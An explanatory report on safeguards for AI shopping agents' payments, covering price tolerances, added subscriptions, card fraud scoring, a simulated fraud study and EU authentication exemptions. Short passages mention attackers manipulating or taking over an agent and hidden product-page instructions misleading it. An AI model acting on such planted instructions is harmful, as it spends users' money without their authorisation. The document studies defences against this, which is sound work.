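The wallet detects that one item was removed, one was added and the total rose by 0.7%. The wallet could accept a substitute if it is the same kind of product, about the same size and at most 10% more expensive. The new coffee costs 6.7% more, so the order goes through and the wallet lists the swap on the receipt.

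Substitutions are common enough for this exception to matter. In *The silliest supermarket substitutions revealed*, Simmonds reports that a November 2025 survey by the UK consumer group Which? found that one in five online grocery shoppers had received a substitution in their latest order. The share ranged from 14% at Iceland to 28% at Sainsbury's. If Ilse orders groceries twice a week and the agent pauses for every substitution, she would get one or two questions a month at the average rate.

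The rate also varies from year to year. According to Which?, Asda's rate was 25% in that survey and 47% a year earlier. Tesco told The Grocer that it fulfils over 97% of online orders exactly as ordered, but 24% of its customers in the 2025 survey reported a substitution. The figures may differ because Tesco counts items instead of whole orders. If a shop replaced 1% of items at random, about 24% of its 27-item orders would contain a substitution.

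Some substitutes are clearly wrong. One Tesco customer received lemon toilet cleaner instead of lemon juice, and a Sainsbury's customer got dog food instead of cat food. A price tolerance alone would often miss such swaps, since five of the eight supermarkets Simmonds compared don't charge more when the substitute is more expensive. Comparing product types would catch the toilet cleaner, but it might miss the dog food if the software classed dog food and cat food together as pet food.

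Ilse could also list acceptable substitutes beforehand. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* allows a set of acceptable items for each line, such as a red or a blue version of the same shoe. A cart fails the check if it contains both shoes or if something is missing, so one sold-out packet of coffee with no listed alternative would hold up all of her groceries.

The wallet should do the comparison itself, because agents don't reliably mention when something has run out. Ning and colleagues found that agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable, but still only about one question for every two tasks.

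Supermarket staff also make many substitutions while packing the order, after the customer has paid, so a check at payment would miss them. The wallet could compare the carts again when the shop captures the money, but by then it may only be able to alert Ilse to the substitutes in her bags. All eight supermarkets let customers return unwanted substitutes for a refund.

### An order that gains a subscription

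Suppose Ilse's agent finds her filter cartridges for €36. At checkout the shop adds membership of its filter club, which is free for the first month and then costs €9.99 a month. Members get €2 off the cartridges.

| | First quote | Cart at payment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cartridges | €36.00 | €34.00 |
| Filter club, first month | – | €0.00 |
| Total today | €36.00 | €34.00 |
| Total over 12 months | €36.00 | €143.89 |

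Today's total has fallen by 5.6%, so a price tolerance alone would not trigger a pause. The extra item and the new subscription would each trigger one. The question should give Ilse the 12-month total, because showing only "total now €34" would make her more likely to approve.

The subscription check works only if the shop's cart data shows that the payments will repeat. If the shop mentions the repeat payments only in its terms, the cart data shows a free item, and a wallet rule that ignored free gifts would let it through. If Ilse pays with a single-use card number, the later charges should fail, although she may still owe the shop the money.

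Shops do add paid extras in this way. In June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered the appliance retailer Marks Electrical to refund nearly 40,000 customers because its website had automatically selected paid services, such as taking away the old appliance. The average refund was about £15. That is less than 4% of the price of a £400 washing machine, so most percentage tolerances would miss it, but counting the items added to the cart would catch it.

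### Why the trigger works from the first day

Both examples compare two versions of the same purchase and use nothing from Ilse's past. The trigger therefore works at a shop she has never used, and even on her first order, when novelty and anomaly triggers have no baseline.

Srivastava and Paul point out another advantage of checks that need only the current request. These checks can safely refuse a payment when some of the information is missing. A rule based on history can't do that, because it would turn away every new customer.

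A seller can't weaken the trigger with a few honest sales, either. But the fraudulent €480 tablet order would still have gone through, because nothing in the cart changed.

### Honest totals move too

The main difficulty is that many shops don't show the full price until checkout. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) used software to check 330 online stores selling in the US and Canada. The software could work out the full total before checkout at only 18 stores. It found the total unclear at 178, because of tax at 137 and shipping at 41, and could not reach a verdict at the rest. The true number of clear stores is probably somewhat higher than 18, since an AI model that audited a sample of the software's verdicts on prices and terms agreed with only 57% of the failing verdicts.

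Ilse would have less trouble with tax, because European shops normally include it in the prices they show consumers. Since May 2025, a US federal rule has required sellers of short-term lodging and live-event tickets to advertise the total price. That price may still leave out government charges and shipping, so a hotel can follow the rule and charge more than the agent first saw.

Other increases are deliberate. In drip pricing, a seller advertises part of the price and reveals further fees during checkout. Alma Economics' *Estimating the Prevalence and Impact of Online Drip Pricing* (2023), a study for the UK government, covered purchases from 525 websites and apps. During checkout, 46% of these sites and apps added at least one fee other than delivery. The share was 72% in transport and communication but 15% in retail. The median mandatory fee was 6% of the advertised price, and the median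 optional fee was 14%. The study estimated that these fees cost UK consumers an extra £595 million to £3.5 billion a year.

The CMA has fined two companies for drip pricing since April 2026. The AA, which runs two driving schools, showed many learners a compulsory £3 booking fee only at checkout and had to refund more than 80,000 of them, according to the CMA. The ticket site StubHub UK left delivery and service fees out of its headline prices and had to refund more than 50,000 customers, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA settles second drip pricing investigation with its direct enforcement toolkit*.

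Pausing may not be enough to stop Ilse from paying a fee revealed during checkout. Alma Economics cites research by Santana, Dallas and Morwitz (2020) showing that people often choose the option with the lowest advertised price and stick with it, even when fees make it more expensive than the alternatives. If she sees only a prompt from the wallet to accept a €3 fee, she may well say yes. Showing her the full totals from two other shops would be more useful.

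### Percentage, fixed amount or stated ceiling

The wallet could allow the total to rise by up to a set percentage or a fixed amount. It could also ignore the change and check only whether the final total is under a ceiling the user stated in advance, such as Ilse's €40 for cartridges. AP2 supports such ceilings through the amount range in its *Payment Mandate*.

| Order and change | 10% tolerance | Tolerance of 5 (£, € or $) | Stated ceiling |
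|---|---|---|---|
| £38 driving lesson, £3 booking fee added | Goes through | Goes through | £40: pauses |
| £400 washing machine, £15 removal service added | Goes through | Pauses | £450: goes through |
| €4 phone cable, €2 delivery added | Pauses | Goes through | €10: goes through |
| $200 monitor, $18 sales tax added | Goes through | Pauses | $230: goes through |

Most users would probably want to be asked about the first two orders but not the last two. The percentage is too loose for expensive goods and too strict for cheap ones, and the fixed amount has the opposite problem. The ceiling gives the best results here, and the count of added items would catch the one order the ceiling misses.

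That result depends on the user choosing a ceiling close to the price. If the learner had said £50, the booking fee would have gone through. Under Ilse's €40 limit, a €25 order could rise by 60% without a pause. A ceiling also doesn't check whether the order contains the right item. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling disputes over agents' purchases, gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $60 at approved merchants. It buys the wrong version of a product, and the payment passes every check.

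It therefore makes sense to use a ceiling and a tolerance together. The ceiling should cover tax and delivery, because the user cares about the whole amount. The tolerance can then be small, perhaps 5% or €5, whichever is less.

### How a seller can stay inside the tolerance

Suppose two shops sell the same cartridges. One quotes and charges €38. The other quotes €36 and adds a €3.50 handling fee at checkout, an increase of 9.7%. With a 10% tolerance and a €40 ceiling, Ilse's agent picks the second shop and pays €39.50 without asking her. Over 10,000 such orders, the second shop collects €35,000 in fees and the honest shop loses the sales.

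A seller may not need to know the tolerance. The median mandatory fee in the UK study was 6%, so at least half of those fees would fall within a 10% tolerance. Lowering the tolerance catches more of these fees but also pauses more honest orders. In Srivastava and Paul's simulations, the tolerance that kept false alarms acceptable missed nearly all overcharging. Keeping the tolerance secret won't help for long, because a seller can try different fees on many orders and see which ones go through.

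A seller can also spread an increase over several steps. Three rises of 4% increase the price by about 12.5%, but each would pass if the wallet compared the cart only with the previous step. The wallet can prevent this by comparing the cart with the reference cart at each step.

The wallet can leave sellers less room to add charges by checking each kind of increase separately. It can calculate the expected tax from the delivery address, allow a set amount for delivery, and pause for any other new fee. The €3.50 handling fee would then cause a pause. The seller could relabel that fee as delivery, so the agent should also compare full totals, including delivery, before it chooses a shop. To do this, it has to fill a cart at each shop and go as far as the payment page, which is tedious for a person but easy for an agent if the shops allow it access.

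A large wallet provider could also track how each seller's totals change. Apart from tax and delivery, an honest seller's prices go down as well as up, so a shop whose totals rise by 9% on almost every order is probably raising them on purpose. This check uses the seller's history, not the buyer's, so it would protect Ilse even on her first order from a shop, provided other customers had already used it.

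## How card fraud scoring combines many weak signals

Card issuers already judge a payment by other customers' experience, as well as by the cardholder's own history and the payment's details. They rarely stop a payment just because the merchant is new or the amount is high. Their software combines dozens or hundreds of signals into one score, an estimate of how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. Most signals are weak, meaning each changes the estimate only a little.

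### From the payment message to the features

Suppose someone uses Ilse's card at 02:40 to pay €240 to an online electronics shop. The message that reaches her bank contains the amount, currency and time, the card number or token, the merchant's name, category code and country, and how the buyer presented the card, such as by chip, by phone or online.

The bank's software compares this message with the card's recent history to calculate *features*, the numbers that the scoring model takes as input:

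| Feature | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Amount against average | €240 / €40 | 6 |
| Time since the last payment | From 21:10 to 02:40 | 5.5 hours |
| Payments to this merchant | Count over the past year | 0 |
| Distance | From Ilse's home to the delivery address, if the bank has it | 310 km |

Distance is more useful in physical shops. If someone pays with the same card in two cities 600 km apart within an hour, at least one of the payments is probably fraudulent.

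The bank has a fraction of a second for all this, so it doesn't reread a year of payments each time. It can keep a short profile of each card and update it after every payment, for instance with

new average = 0.95 × old average + 0.05 × latest amount

The €240 payment would raise Ilse's average from €40 to €50. If the payment turns out to be fraud, the bank should remove it from the average, because otherwise the thief's next purchase will look less unusual.

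Other features come from everyone else's payments, such as the number of cards used at the shop in the past hour and the share of its payments that customers later disputed. Suppose 200 people report fraud this week, and 150 of them bought petrol at the same station in March. A criminal probably copied their cards there, so the bank can watch the station's other customers more closely, even though their own histories show no sign of the risk.

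The card networks see the widest range of payments because they carry them for thousands of banks. Visa alone processes roughly a billion payments a day, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Visa Joins Growing Alarm Over AI-Powered Risks* (2026). The networks also calculate their own scores and send them to the issuer, whose model can use them as additional features.

### From rules to foundation models

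The first fraud systems were lists of rules, such as one that declined a card after its fifth use in a day, and staff wrote and retired each rule by hand. In 1992 HNC Software released Falcon, which kept a profile of each card and fed it into a neural network. Researchers also tried training several models and combining their outputs, an approach called meta-learning. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) cites a 1997 paper on it.

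In the 2000s, researchers added more aggregated features, such as the total a card had spent in one category over the past week. Boosted trees became popular in the 2010s, and XGBoost, a program for training them first released in 2014, remains a common choice. The accuracy figures from those years are out of date because both the fraud and the defences have changed.

Newer models process a card's payments in order, much as a language model processes words. Developers can first train such a model to predict the next payment, which requires no examples of fraud, and then adapt it to detect fraud using fewer known cases. Payment companies have recently built large versions, called foundation models, that serve several purposes. Stripe announced one in 2025. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) cites two that Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, described in 2026. The paper's own sequence model is also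 designed to need fewer labelled examples.

In June, Visa (2026) announced its Large Transaction Model, trained on billions of transactions. Visa says the model detects more fraud and reduces *false declines*, which are legitimate payments that a bank or merchant refuses on suspicion of fraud. The announcement includes no figures for either claim.

### One score, worked through

Suppose 1 card payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a very small model uses only three signals (all the numbers are made up):

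| Signal | Share of legitimate payments | Share of fraudulent payments | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New merchant | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| Amount above €100 | 6% | 48% | 8 |
| Between midnight and 5 a.m. | 2% | 20% | 10 |

If the signals are independent within each group, Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio for each signal:

odds of fraud = (1/999) × 4 × 8 × 10 ≈ 0.32

Odds of 0.32 to 1 equal a probability of 24%. The absence of a signal lowers the odds of fraud in the same way. A familiar merchant divides the odds by four, because 20% of fraudulent payments go to familiar merchants, compared with 80% of legitimate ones.

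| Signals present | Probability of fraud |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.01% |
| New merchant only | 0.18% |
| High amount only | 0.16% |
| Odd hour only | 0.14% |
| New merchant and high amount | 2.5% |
| New merchant and odd hour | 2.2% |
| High amount and odd hour | 2.0% |
| All three | 24% |

If the new merchant is the only signal, fewer than 1 payment in 500 is fraudulent, but if the amount is also high and the hour is odd, about 1 in 4 is fraudulent.

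Real signals are rarely independent. For example, people often buy expensive things, such as flights and furniture, from merchants they have never used. If 12% of legitimate payments to new merchants were above €100, instead of 6%, a high amount would be weaker evidence of fraud at a new merchant, and the probability of fraud given all three signals would fall from 24% to 14%.

Boosted trees can learn such connections from the data. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether the merchant is new and, if so, whether the amount is high, and adds points to the score or subtracts them. Training builds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The final score is the sum of the points from perhaps several hundred trees, converted into a probability.

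The bank then needs two cutoffs. It might approve payments below 1%, require a 3-D Secure check between 1% and 20%, and decline anything above that. With these cutoffs, a new merchant alone would go through and any two signals would lead to a check. The €240 order at 02:40 has all three, so the bank would decline it at 24% but only challenge it at 14%. The difference matters to a genuine buyer, who can pass a check in a few seconds but may lose the purchase after a decline. (European payment law sets its own conditions on using such scores to skip identity checks.)

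### Why a combination does better than a single trigger

The same made-up numbers allow a comparison between the score and simpler rules. Here the only bad purchases are fraudulent ones.

| Rule | False alarm rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New merchant | 20% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Amount above €100 | 6% | 48% | 0.8% |
| Between midnight and 5 a.m. | 2% | 20% | 1.0% |
| Any of the three | 26% | 92% | 0.3% |
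| Score above 1% | 1.7% | 49% | 2.8% |

The score has about the same recall as the €100 limit with less than a third of the false alarms, and it does better than the night-time rule on every measure. At 25 purchases a month, pausing on any one signal would interrupt a customer like Ilse six or seven times a month, while the score would interrupt her about five times a year.

Combining signals helps because legitimate purchases often have one unusual feature but seldom several at once. In this example, all three signals appear together in about 1 legitimate payment in 4,200 and 1 fraudulent payment in 13. A rule that looks at only one signal can't use that information. In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved more generally that if the probabilities behind a score are right, no other rule using the same signals can achieve higher recall without more false alarms.

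But a score can't make up for missing information. To catch 82% of the fraud with these three signals, the bank would have to lower its cutoff until the false alarm rate reached 20%, which is hardly better than the merchant rule. A fake shop that sells Ilse's agent €38 filter cartridges at midday shows only one of the signals, so a score with a 1% cutoff would let the payment through. Real models do better mainly because they have many more signals, including some about the shop.

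Some signals, such as the changed account number on the builder's invoice, are also strong enough to justify a pause on their own.

### Labels that arrive months late

A fraud model learns from past payments labeled fraudulent or legitimate. Most fraud labels come from cardholders' complaints. A cardholder might notice a strange payment the next morning, or might not complain until near the end of the usual 120-day dispute period.

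Suppose thieves made 100 fraudulent payments in October, and customers had reported 60 of them by the end of the month. A model trained that day would treat the other 40 as legitimate. If the bank waited four months, it would have nearly all the labels, but the training data would not include any tricks that criminals had invented since. One compromise is to use older disputes for most of the training and add recent cases that the bank's own investigators have confirmed.

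When a bank declines a payment, no money moves, so nobody disputes it, and the bank may never find out whether it was genuine. If the bank declined every night-time order, it would stop collecting evidence about whether those orders were risky. It can approve a small random sample of them to find out, though this lets some fraud through.

Fraud disputes also leave out many of the purchases that matter to an agent's user. If Ilse's agent buys the wrong cartridge, she will probably return it, and her bank will record an ordinary refund. When her wallet pauses a purchase, it gets a better label because she answers the question directly, often within minutes. These answers don't cover the purchases it let through, so it should count returns and complaints too.

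### A test with simulated agents

There is little public data on payments by real agents. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) used simulated ones to test a scoring system called the Autonomous Commerce Agent Guard System (ACAGS). Ogunsusi is a fraud risk manager at American Express.

The study started with 1,296,675 computer-generated card transactions, 7,506 of them fraudulent. It then added 1,422 simulated agents, each with an identity, a trust score, a spending limit and a permitted scope, and 12,317 transactions representing five kinds of attack. The behavioural features were similar to those in Ilse's example and included the amount relative to past spending, the hour, the time since the last transaction, and the customer's history with the merchant and category. Ogunsusi calculated them only from earlier transactions,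 so that the model could not learn from later ones.

The study measured performance mainly with the F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Over ten runs, the average F1 was 0.52 with basic transaction features, 0.67 with behavioural features added, and 0.69 with agent features as well. Most of the gain came from the customer's history, which is encouraging for triggers that use a baseline. The exact figures need some caution because the same kind of model scored 0.79 in a separate comparison of four kinds, and the study does not explain the gap.

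The full system rejected clear violations of the agent's permissions and sent uncertain cases to review. Out of 259,335 test transactions, it approved 98.6%, reviewed 0.73% and rejected 0.67%. It reviewed or rejected 1.03% of the legitimate transactions and 65.1% of the fraudulent ones. It automatically approved the other 34.9% of the fraudulent transactions.

About 27% of the escalated transactions were fraudulent, compared with 0.58% of all transactions. The system escalated a larger share of fraud by value than by number of transactions, catching 82.7% of the money in fraudulent transactions. The frauds it escalated averaged about $690 and the ones it approved about $270, so it shared some of a fixed limit's weakness at catching small frauds.

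Results for the five attacks varied more:

| Simulated attack | Detected | What the system did |
|---|---:|---|
| Agent acts outside its permitted scope | 100% | Rejected all |
| Someone abuses the spending authority given to an agent | 100% | Rejected all |
| Agent behaves very differently from usual | 99.8% | Reviewed 98% |
| Attacker impersonates a trusted agent | 99.7% | Reviewed 83%, rejected 16% |
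| Attacker manipulates or takes over a genuine agent | 72.3% | Reviewed 73%, approved 27% |

The last attack is the most similar to an induced purchase. The agent has valid credentials and may stay within its permissions, so its behaviour is the only sign of the attack.

### What a simulation cannot show

The two perfect results are true almost by definition, because the simulated attacker broke the agent's permissions and the system rejected anything that broke them. Outside a simulation, the hard part is writing permissions narrow enough to block bad purchases but wide enough to allow the ones the user wants.

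A program that generates card transactions also follows fixed patterns, which a model can learn more easily than the habits of real people. In this data, fraudulent payments tended to be larger and were more common late at night. Real thieves can switch to small lunchtime purchases once they notice that large night-time orders fail, but the simulated ones never adapted. The hour may also mean little for an agent that buys whenever a price drops. Every label was complete and correct from the start, so the months of waiting for disputes did not affect the results.

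Even the 1.03% is hard to interpret, because some of the apparent false alarms may have been attacks that the system caught. The simulation contained more attacks than the original data contained frauds, so at least 4,800 of the attacks seem to have been on transactions labelled legitimate. Real merchants report higher rates. In a 2026 survey commissioned by two Visa companies, 65% of merchants said they wrongly challenged or declined between 2% and 10% of legitimate customers.

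The study is reasonable evidence that a customer's history adds useful information to a fraud score, but only weak evidence of how often a real system would interrupt Ilse or how many compromised agents it would stop.

### What a wallet or agent developer lacks

Suppose a new wallet has 10,000 customers who each make 25 purchases a month. It would record 250,000 purchases a month, about as many as Visa processes in 22 seconds. If 1 in 1,000 were fraudulent, the wallet would have 250 examples of fraud a month, divided among many tricks. A fake shop's earlier victims would probably be customers of other wallets.

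The wallet also can't see what its customers buy without it, or how often other banks' customers have disputed a merchant's payments. An agent developer without a wallet may know even less, since it might not find out whether the user later got a refund.

The agent software has the user's request and the full cart, which card networks normally lack, and the networks' models are mainly built to detect stolen cards. Suresh, who leads work on agent payments at the payment processor Worldpay, argues in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that models built to judge whether a shopper is trustworthy don't work when an agent is paying, because what matters then is what the shopper authorised. If Ilse's own agent buys the wrong cartridge with her own card from a shop she often uses, there is no sign of a stolen card for the model to detect.

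A small wallet could start with a simple points system that includes the network's score as one signal. For example, it could give two points for a new merchant, two for a new category, three for an amount above €100 and three for an unexplained fee, and pause any purchase that gets five or more. A €15 book from a new shop would get two points and go through, while a €240 order from the same shop would get five and be paused. These weights are guesses, but the wallet could adjust them as Ilse approves and refuses purchases.

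### What Visa and Mastercard released in 2026

Both networks now sell or test tools for payments by agents, partly to stop fraud systems from blocking legitimate agents. Visa's chief product officer, Forestell (2026), says in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* that older systems often flag a legitimate agent as a threat because it looks like an attacker's bot.

Visa's announcement in June included a directory of agents and merchants it has verified. Visa is also adding data to its payment tokens about the type of transaction, where the token is being used and who is paying. A new "token assurance signal" will summarise how the token was set up and how it has been used since, and issuers can include it in their scores. This could help a bank recognise Ilse's usual agent even at a shop she has never used. Visa's separate Agent Score rates merchants' websites on how easily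 agents can use them.

Issuers are still testing how their systems handle payments made by AI agents. Visa launched Agentic Ready, a programme for this testing, in Europe in March (Visa, 2026). Forestell reported in September that more than 150 issuers were taking part.

Mastercard has released less detail. Its Merchant Trust Services uses network data to identify risky merchants earlier, according to its second-quarter review (Mastercard, 2026). This may be the most useful of the new tools for an agent's user, because it helps identify fake shops, while the user's own purchase history can only show that a shop is new to them. At the end of September, the company added "trust and intelligence services" to Agent Pay, its programme for agent payments, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Deploys New Risk Insights to Support Agentic Payments* (2026).

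*Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that the two networks are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared protocol for identifying agents. A verified identity would help against impersonation, but a hidden instruction on a product page can mislead a verified agent too. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent comes closer to addressing that problem. According to Mastercard (2026), Agent Pay uses it to link each purchase to what the consumer authorised. If Ilse authorised "filter cartridges under €40", that record could expose an order for gift cards, but a €38 cartridge that doesn't fit her filter would still match it.

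## The European rule that combines risk scoring with amount ceilings

A bank in the European Union may use a fraud score to skip the identity check on an online payment, but only up to certain amounts and only while its own fraud rate stays low.

The identity check, called strong customer authentication, requires two different kinds of proof: something the customer knows, such as a PIN, something they have, or something they are. Card payments usually go through 3-D Secure for this. For remote payments, the approval must also apply to only one amount and one payee. If Ilse approves €38 for a filter shop, a thief can't use that approval to take €380 or to pay someone else. But the approval doesn't cover the contents of the cart, so she could pass the check and still receive the wrong cartridge.

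Ilse must be present for every check, so how much her agent can buy alone depends largely on the exemptions. One covers trusted payees, and another covers remote payments of up to €30. The bank can keep using the €30 exemption until payments since the last check total more than €100 or, if it chooses to count payments instead, until there have been five. A successful check resets the total or count. Transaction risk analysis is the exemption that depends on a customer's history.

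### Three conditions that must all hold

Article 18 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389, *Transaction risk analysis*, lets a payment provider skip the check on a remote payment if all of these are true:

- The provider's fraud rate for that type of payment is no higher than a reference rate.
- The amount is no higher than the ceiling that goes with that reference rate.
- A real-time analysis has found no abnormal signal.

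The regulation's annex sets the rates and ceilings:

| Amount of the payment | Highest fraud rate allowed, cards | Highest fraud rate allowed, bank transfers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Up to €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| Up to €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| Up to €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Above €500 the exemption is never available. Below that, any one of six signals rules it out:

- abnormal spending or behaviour by the payer
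- unusual information about the payer's device or software
- malware in any session of the authentication procedure
- a known fraud scenario
- an abnormal location of the payer
- a high-risk location of the payee

The provider must also calculate a risk score for each payment from at least four factors. The first three, which require a baseline of past payments, are the customer's previous spending patterns, the payment history of each of the provider's customers, and any abnormal pattern compared with the customer's own history. The fourth is the locations of the payer and payee, if the provider supplied the device or software.

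Article 18 doesn't define how far from normal a payment must be to count as abnormal, so each provider sets its own cutoff. Some cutoffs would have no effect here, such as the €1,098 one for Jonas, because a payment that large doesn't qualify anyway. The device and location signals could make an agent that pays from a server abroad look abnormal on every purchase until the bank learns to recognise it.

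Suppose Ilse's bank has a card fraud rate of 0.05%, and no other exemption applies:

| Payment | Highest rate allowed | Abnormal signal | Result |
|---|---:|---|---|
| €90 | 0.13% | None | Bank may skip the check |
| €240 | 0.06% | None | Bank may skip the check |
| €300 | 0.01% | None | Bank must check |
| €90, the sixth payment in an hour to a gift-card seller | 0.13% | Abnormal spending pattern | Bank must check |

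The ceiling works as a fixed limit and the signals as novelty or anomaly triggers, and any one of them is enough to bring Ilse back. The rule also links the check to the bank's results, which neither a limit nor a trigger does on its own. If the bank cut its fraud rate to 0.01%, it could skip the check on the €300 payment too.

### How a provider earns the exemption and loses it

Article 19 defines the fraud rate as

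fraud rate = value of fraudulent remote payments / value of all remote payments

over a rolling 90 days, separately for cards and for bank transfers. A bank with €200 million of remote card payments and €100,000 of fraud has a rate of 0.05%. Fraud counts even if the bank recovers the money, and the total includes payments that went through the check.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the technical rules, confirmed in *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)* that providers can't calculate a separate fraud rate for each band of amounts. If a bank's fraud rate for all remote card payments is 0.10%, it can't exempt payments between €100 and €250, even if it has very little fraud on them.

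Auditors must review the model and the reported rates every year. If its rate rises to 0.07%, the bank must immediately tell its supervisor and explain how it will bring the rate down. After two consecutive quarters above 0.06%, it has to stop exempting card payments between €100 and €250, though it can continue below €100. It can resume after one quarter at or below 0.06%.

A card payment involves two providers, the customer's bank and the merchant's. According to the EBA's *Criteria for the application of the transaction risk analysis (TRA) exemption*, only the provider that wants to use the exemption needs a low enough fraud rate. The merchant's bank can therefore propose skipping the check even if Ilse's bank has too much fraud to use the exemption itself. Ilse's bank makes the final decision and can accept the proposal, require the check, or decline the payment if a check is technically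 impossible.

The provider that uses the exemption is liable for unauthorised payments. Ilse's bank has to refund her unless she acted fraudulently, and if the merchant's bank chose to skip the check, it generally has to reimburse Ilse's bank. This gives both banks a reason to be careful, but it helps Ilse only with payments she didn't authorise. If her agent buys the wrong cartridge while acting within its instructions, she probably can't use this rule to get her money back.

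Customers also bear more of the fraud losses than the rule suggests. The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) puts their share of card fraud losses in 2024 at 38%, whether or not the payment was checked.

### How much banks use it, and how much fraud follows

In 2024, providers applied strong customer authentication to about 64% of electronic card payments by value but only 40% by number, mainly because contactless payments in shops are usually exempt. Among remote card payments made without this authentication, about 29% used transaction risk analysis, the most common exemption. Another 22% were merchant-initiated payments, where a shop charges the customer under an earlier agreement. Providers reported a further 26% as outside the scope of the law, and the EBA and ECB want that classification investigated.

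Their fraud rates for remote card payments without the check, as a share of the money paid, were:

| Reason for skipping the check | First half of 2024 | Second half of 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Secure corporate payment systems | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| Trusted payee | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Transaction risk analysis | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| Low value | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| Recurring payment | 0.14% | 0.13% |
| Merchant-initiated payment | 0.15% | 0.12% |
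| Other | 0.18% | 0.16% |

The fraud rate for all remote card payments in 2024, checked or not, was 0.091%. Payments that banks had scored as low-risk therefore had about as much fraud as the average remote payment. That looks unimpressive, although the average includes many payments where a check had already stopped some of the fraud. The result was worse for e-money, such as prepaid balances, where payments exempted through risk analysis had a fraud rate of 0.142%, almost eight times the rate for e-money as a whole.

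A provider with an average card fraud rate of 0.091% could use the exemption only up to €100. The average fraudulent card payment was €76, and the EBA and ECB suggest that criminals keep amounts low to avoid detection or the check. They also suspect that fraudsters target payments likely to qualify for common exemptions.

### Why these rates don't measure the effect of the check

Within the European Economic Area, card payments without the check had about twice the fraud rate of those with it. Among bank transfers, the checked ones had the higher fraud rate. Banks don't choose at random which payments to check, so these differences don't show that the check reduces fraud on cards or increases it on transfers.

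Suppose a bank receives 10,000 risky payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, and 90,000 safer ones, of which 90 are fraudulent. It checks only the risky payments and stops 80 of the 100 frauds among them. The 20 it misses still leave the checked payments with a fraud rate of about 0.2%, twice the 0.1% among the unchecked ones.

Something similar probably happens with transfers. Many exempt transfers go between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems, where there is little fraud anyway. The card comparison has the same problem and some others, since unchecked card payments include both low-risk contactless payments in shops and high-risk online ones.

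A bank could learn more by checking a random 5% of the payments that qualify for the exemption. The difference in fraud rates between these and the other 95% would show what the check achieves for low-risk payments. The bank couldn't run the opposite test by skipping the check on a random sample of high-risk payments, because it has to check those.

### What the new Payment Services Regulation changes

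The EU is replacing the law behind these rules with a Payment Services Regulation. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A European Parliament committee approved the rules on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The regulation will apply in stages between 18 and 21 months after publication (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Ue*), so the current rules should last until at least mid-2028.

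Under the new law, providers that fail to monitor payments may have to refund the customer, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2026) explains. Providers will also have to offer spending limits, according to A&O Shearman's *European Council and Parliament reach provisional agreement on EU payments package*. The EBA will write new technical standards, as Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* notes, so the reference rates and ceilings could change.

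The April compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), states that an unusual payment order is not in itself an objectively justified reason to suspect fraud. A bank would therefore need some further reason to refuse an unusual payment as suspected fraud, whereas under Article 18 an abnormal spending pattern is enough to require a check. It seems sensible for a wallet to make the same distinction and ask Ilse about an unusual purchase rather than block it just for being unusual.

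Under the same text, a bank that suspends a suspicious payment must give the customer enough information to understand the risks it has identified. It must also try to reach them before the deadline for completing the payment, normally the end of the next business day. Instant transfers are too fast for this and have separate rules. The main difference from a pause is that the bank then makes the decision itself.

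### Whether an agent's purchase needs the check

If an agent's purchases counted as merchant-initiated, they could skip the check without meeting any of the conditions in Article 18. Matt Berryman, who works in payment authentication, argues in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT* that they don't count as merchant-initiated under the Council's text. The test is who triggers the payment, and a customer who tells an agent to buy something triggers it. The text also requires an agreement between the customer and the merchant, but the customer usually gives the mandate to the agent. A label in the 3-D Secure message doesn't determine whether a payment is merchant-initiated, because it only records what the sender calls the payment.

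A customer could still give a standing mandate to the merchant itself, and would normally have to pass a check when setting it up online. Amazon's automatic purchases at a target price seem closer to this arrangement, since the customer sets the condition with the shop. Such a mandate would not help Ilse's agent buy from whichever shop is cheapest.

Signing an AP2 mandate with a fingerprint probably doesn't solve the problem either. An open mandate can allow any price up to $1,000 without naming a seller, but the check must be tied to a specific amount and payee. If Berryman is right, an agent that shops around while its user is away will often depend on transaction risk analysis. For a €300 purchase through a bank with a 0.05% fraud rate, Ilse would have to confirm the payment herself, even if her wallet didn't require it.

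### Earning the right to skip questions

A wallet could copy this design for its own pauses. It would start by asking the customer about nearly every purchase and raise the ceiling for unsupervised purchases as its record improved, though an abnormal signal would still pause a purchase below the ceiling. Raising the ceiling on this basis is better than raising it because developers feel confident in a new model, since the evidence comes from customers' real purchases.

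The reference rates would have to be different, because bad purchases are a much broader category than fraudulent payments. With Ilse's base rate of 1%, a wallet would never get below 0.13%. It might instead allow purchases up to €50 without asking the user while bad purchases make up less than 1% of spending, and up to €150 once they fall below 0.3%.

Liability is harder to copy because few free wallets could afford to refund every bad purchase. If 1% of a customer's €1,000 monthly spending goes on bad purchases, refunding them all would cost the wallet about €10 a month, less whatever the shops give back. But without some liability, a wallet that profits from more purchases has an incentive to count fewer of them as bad.

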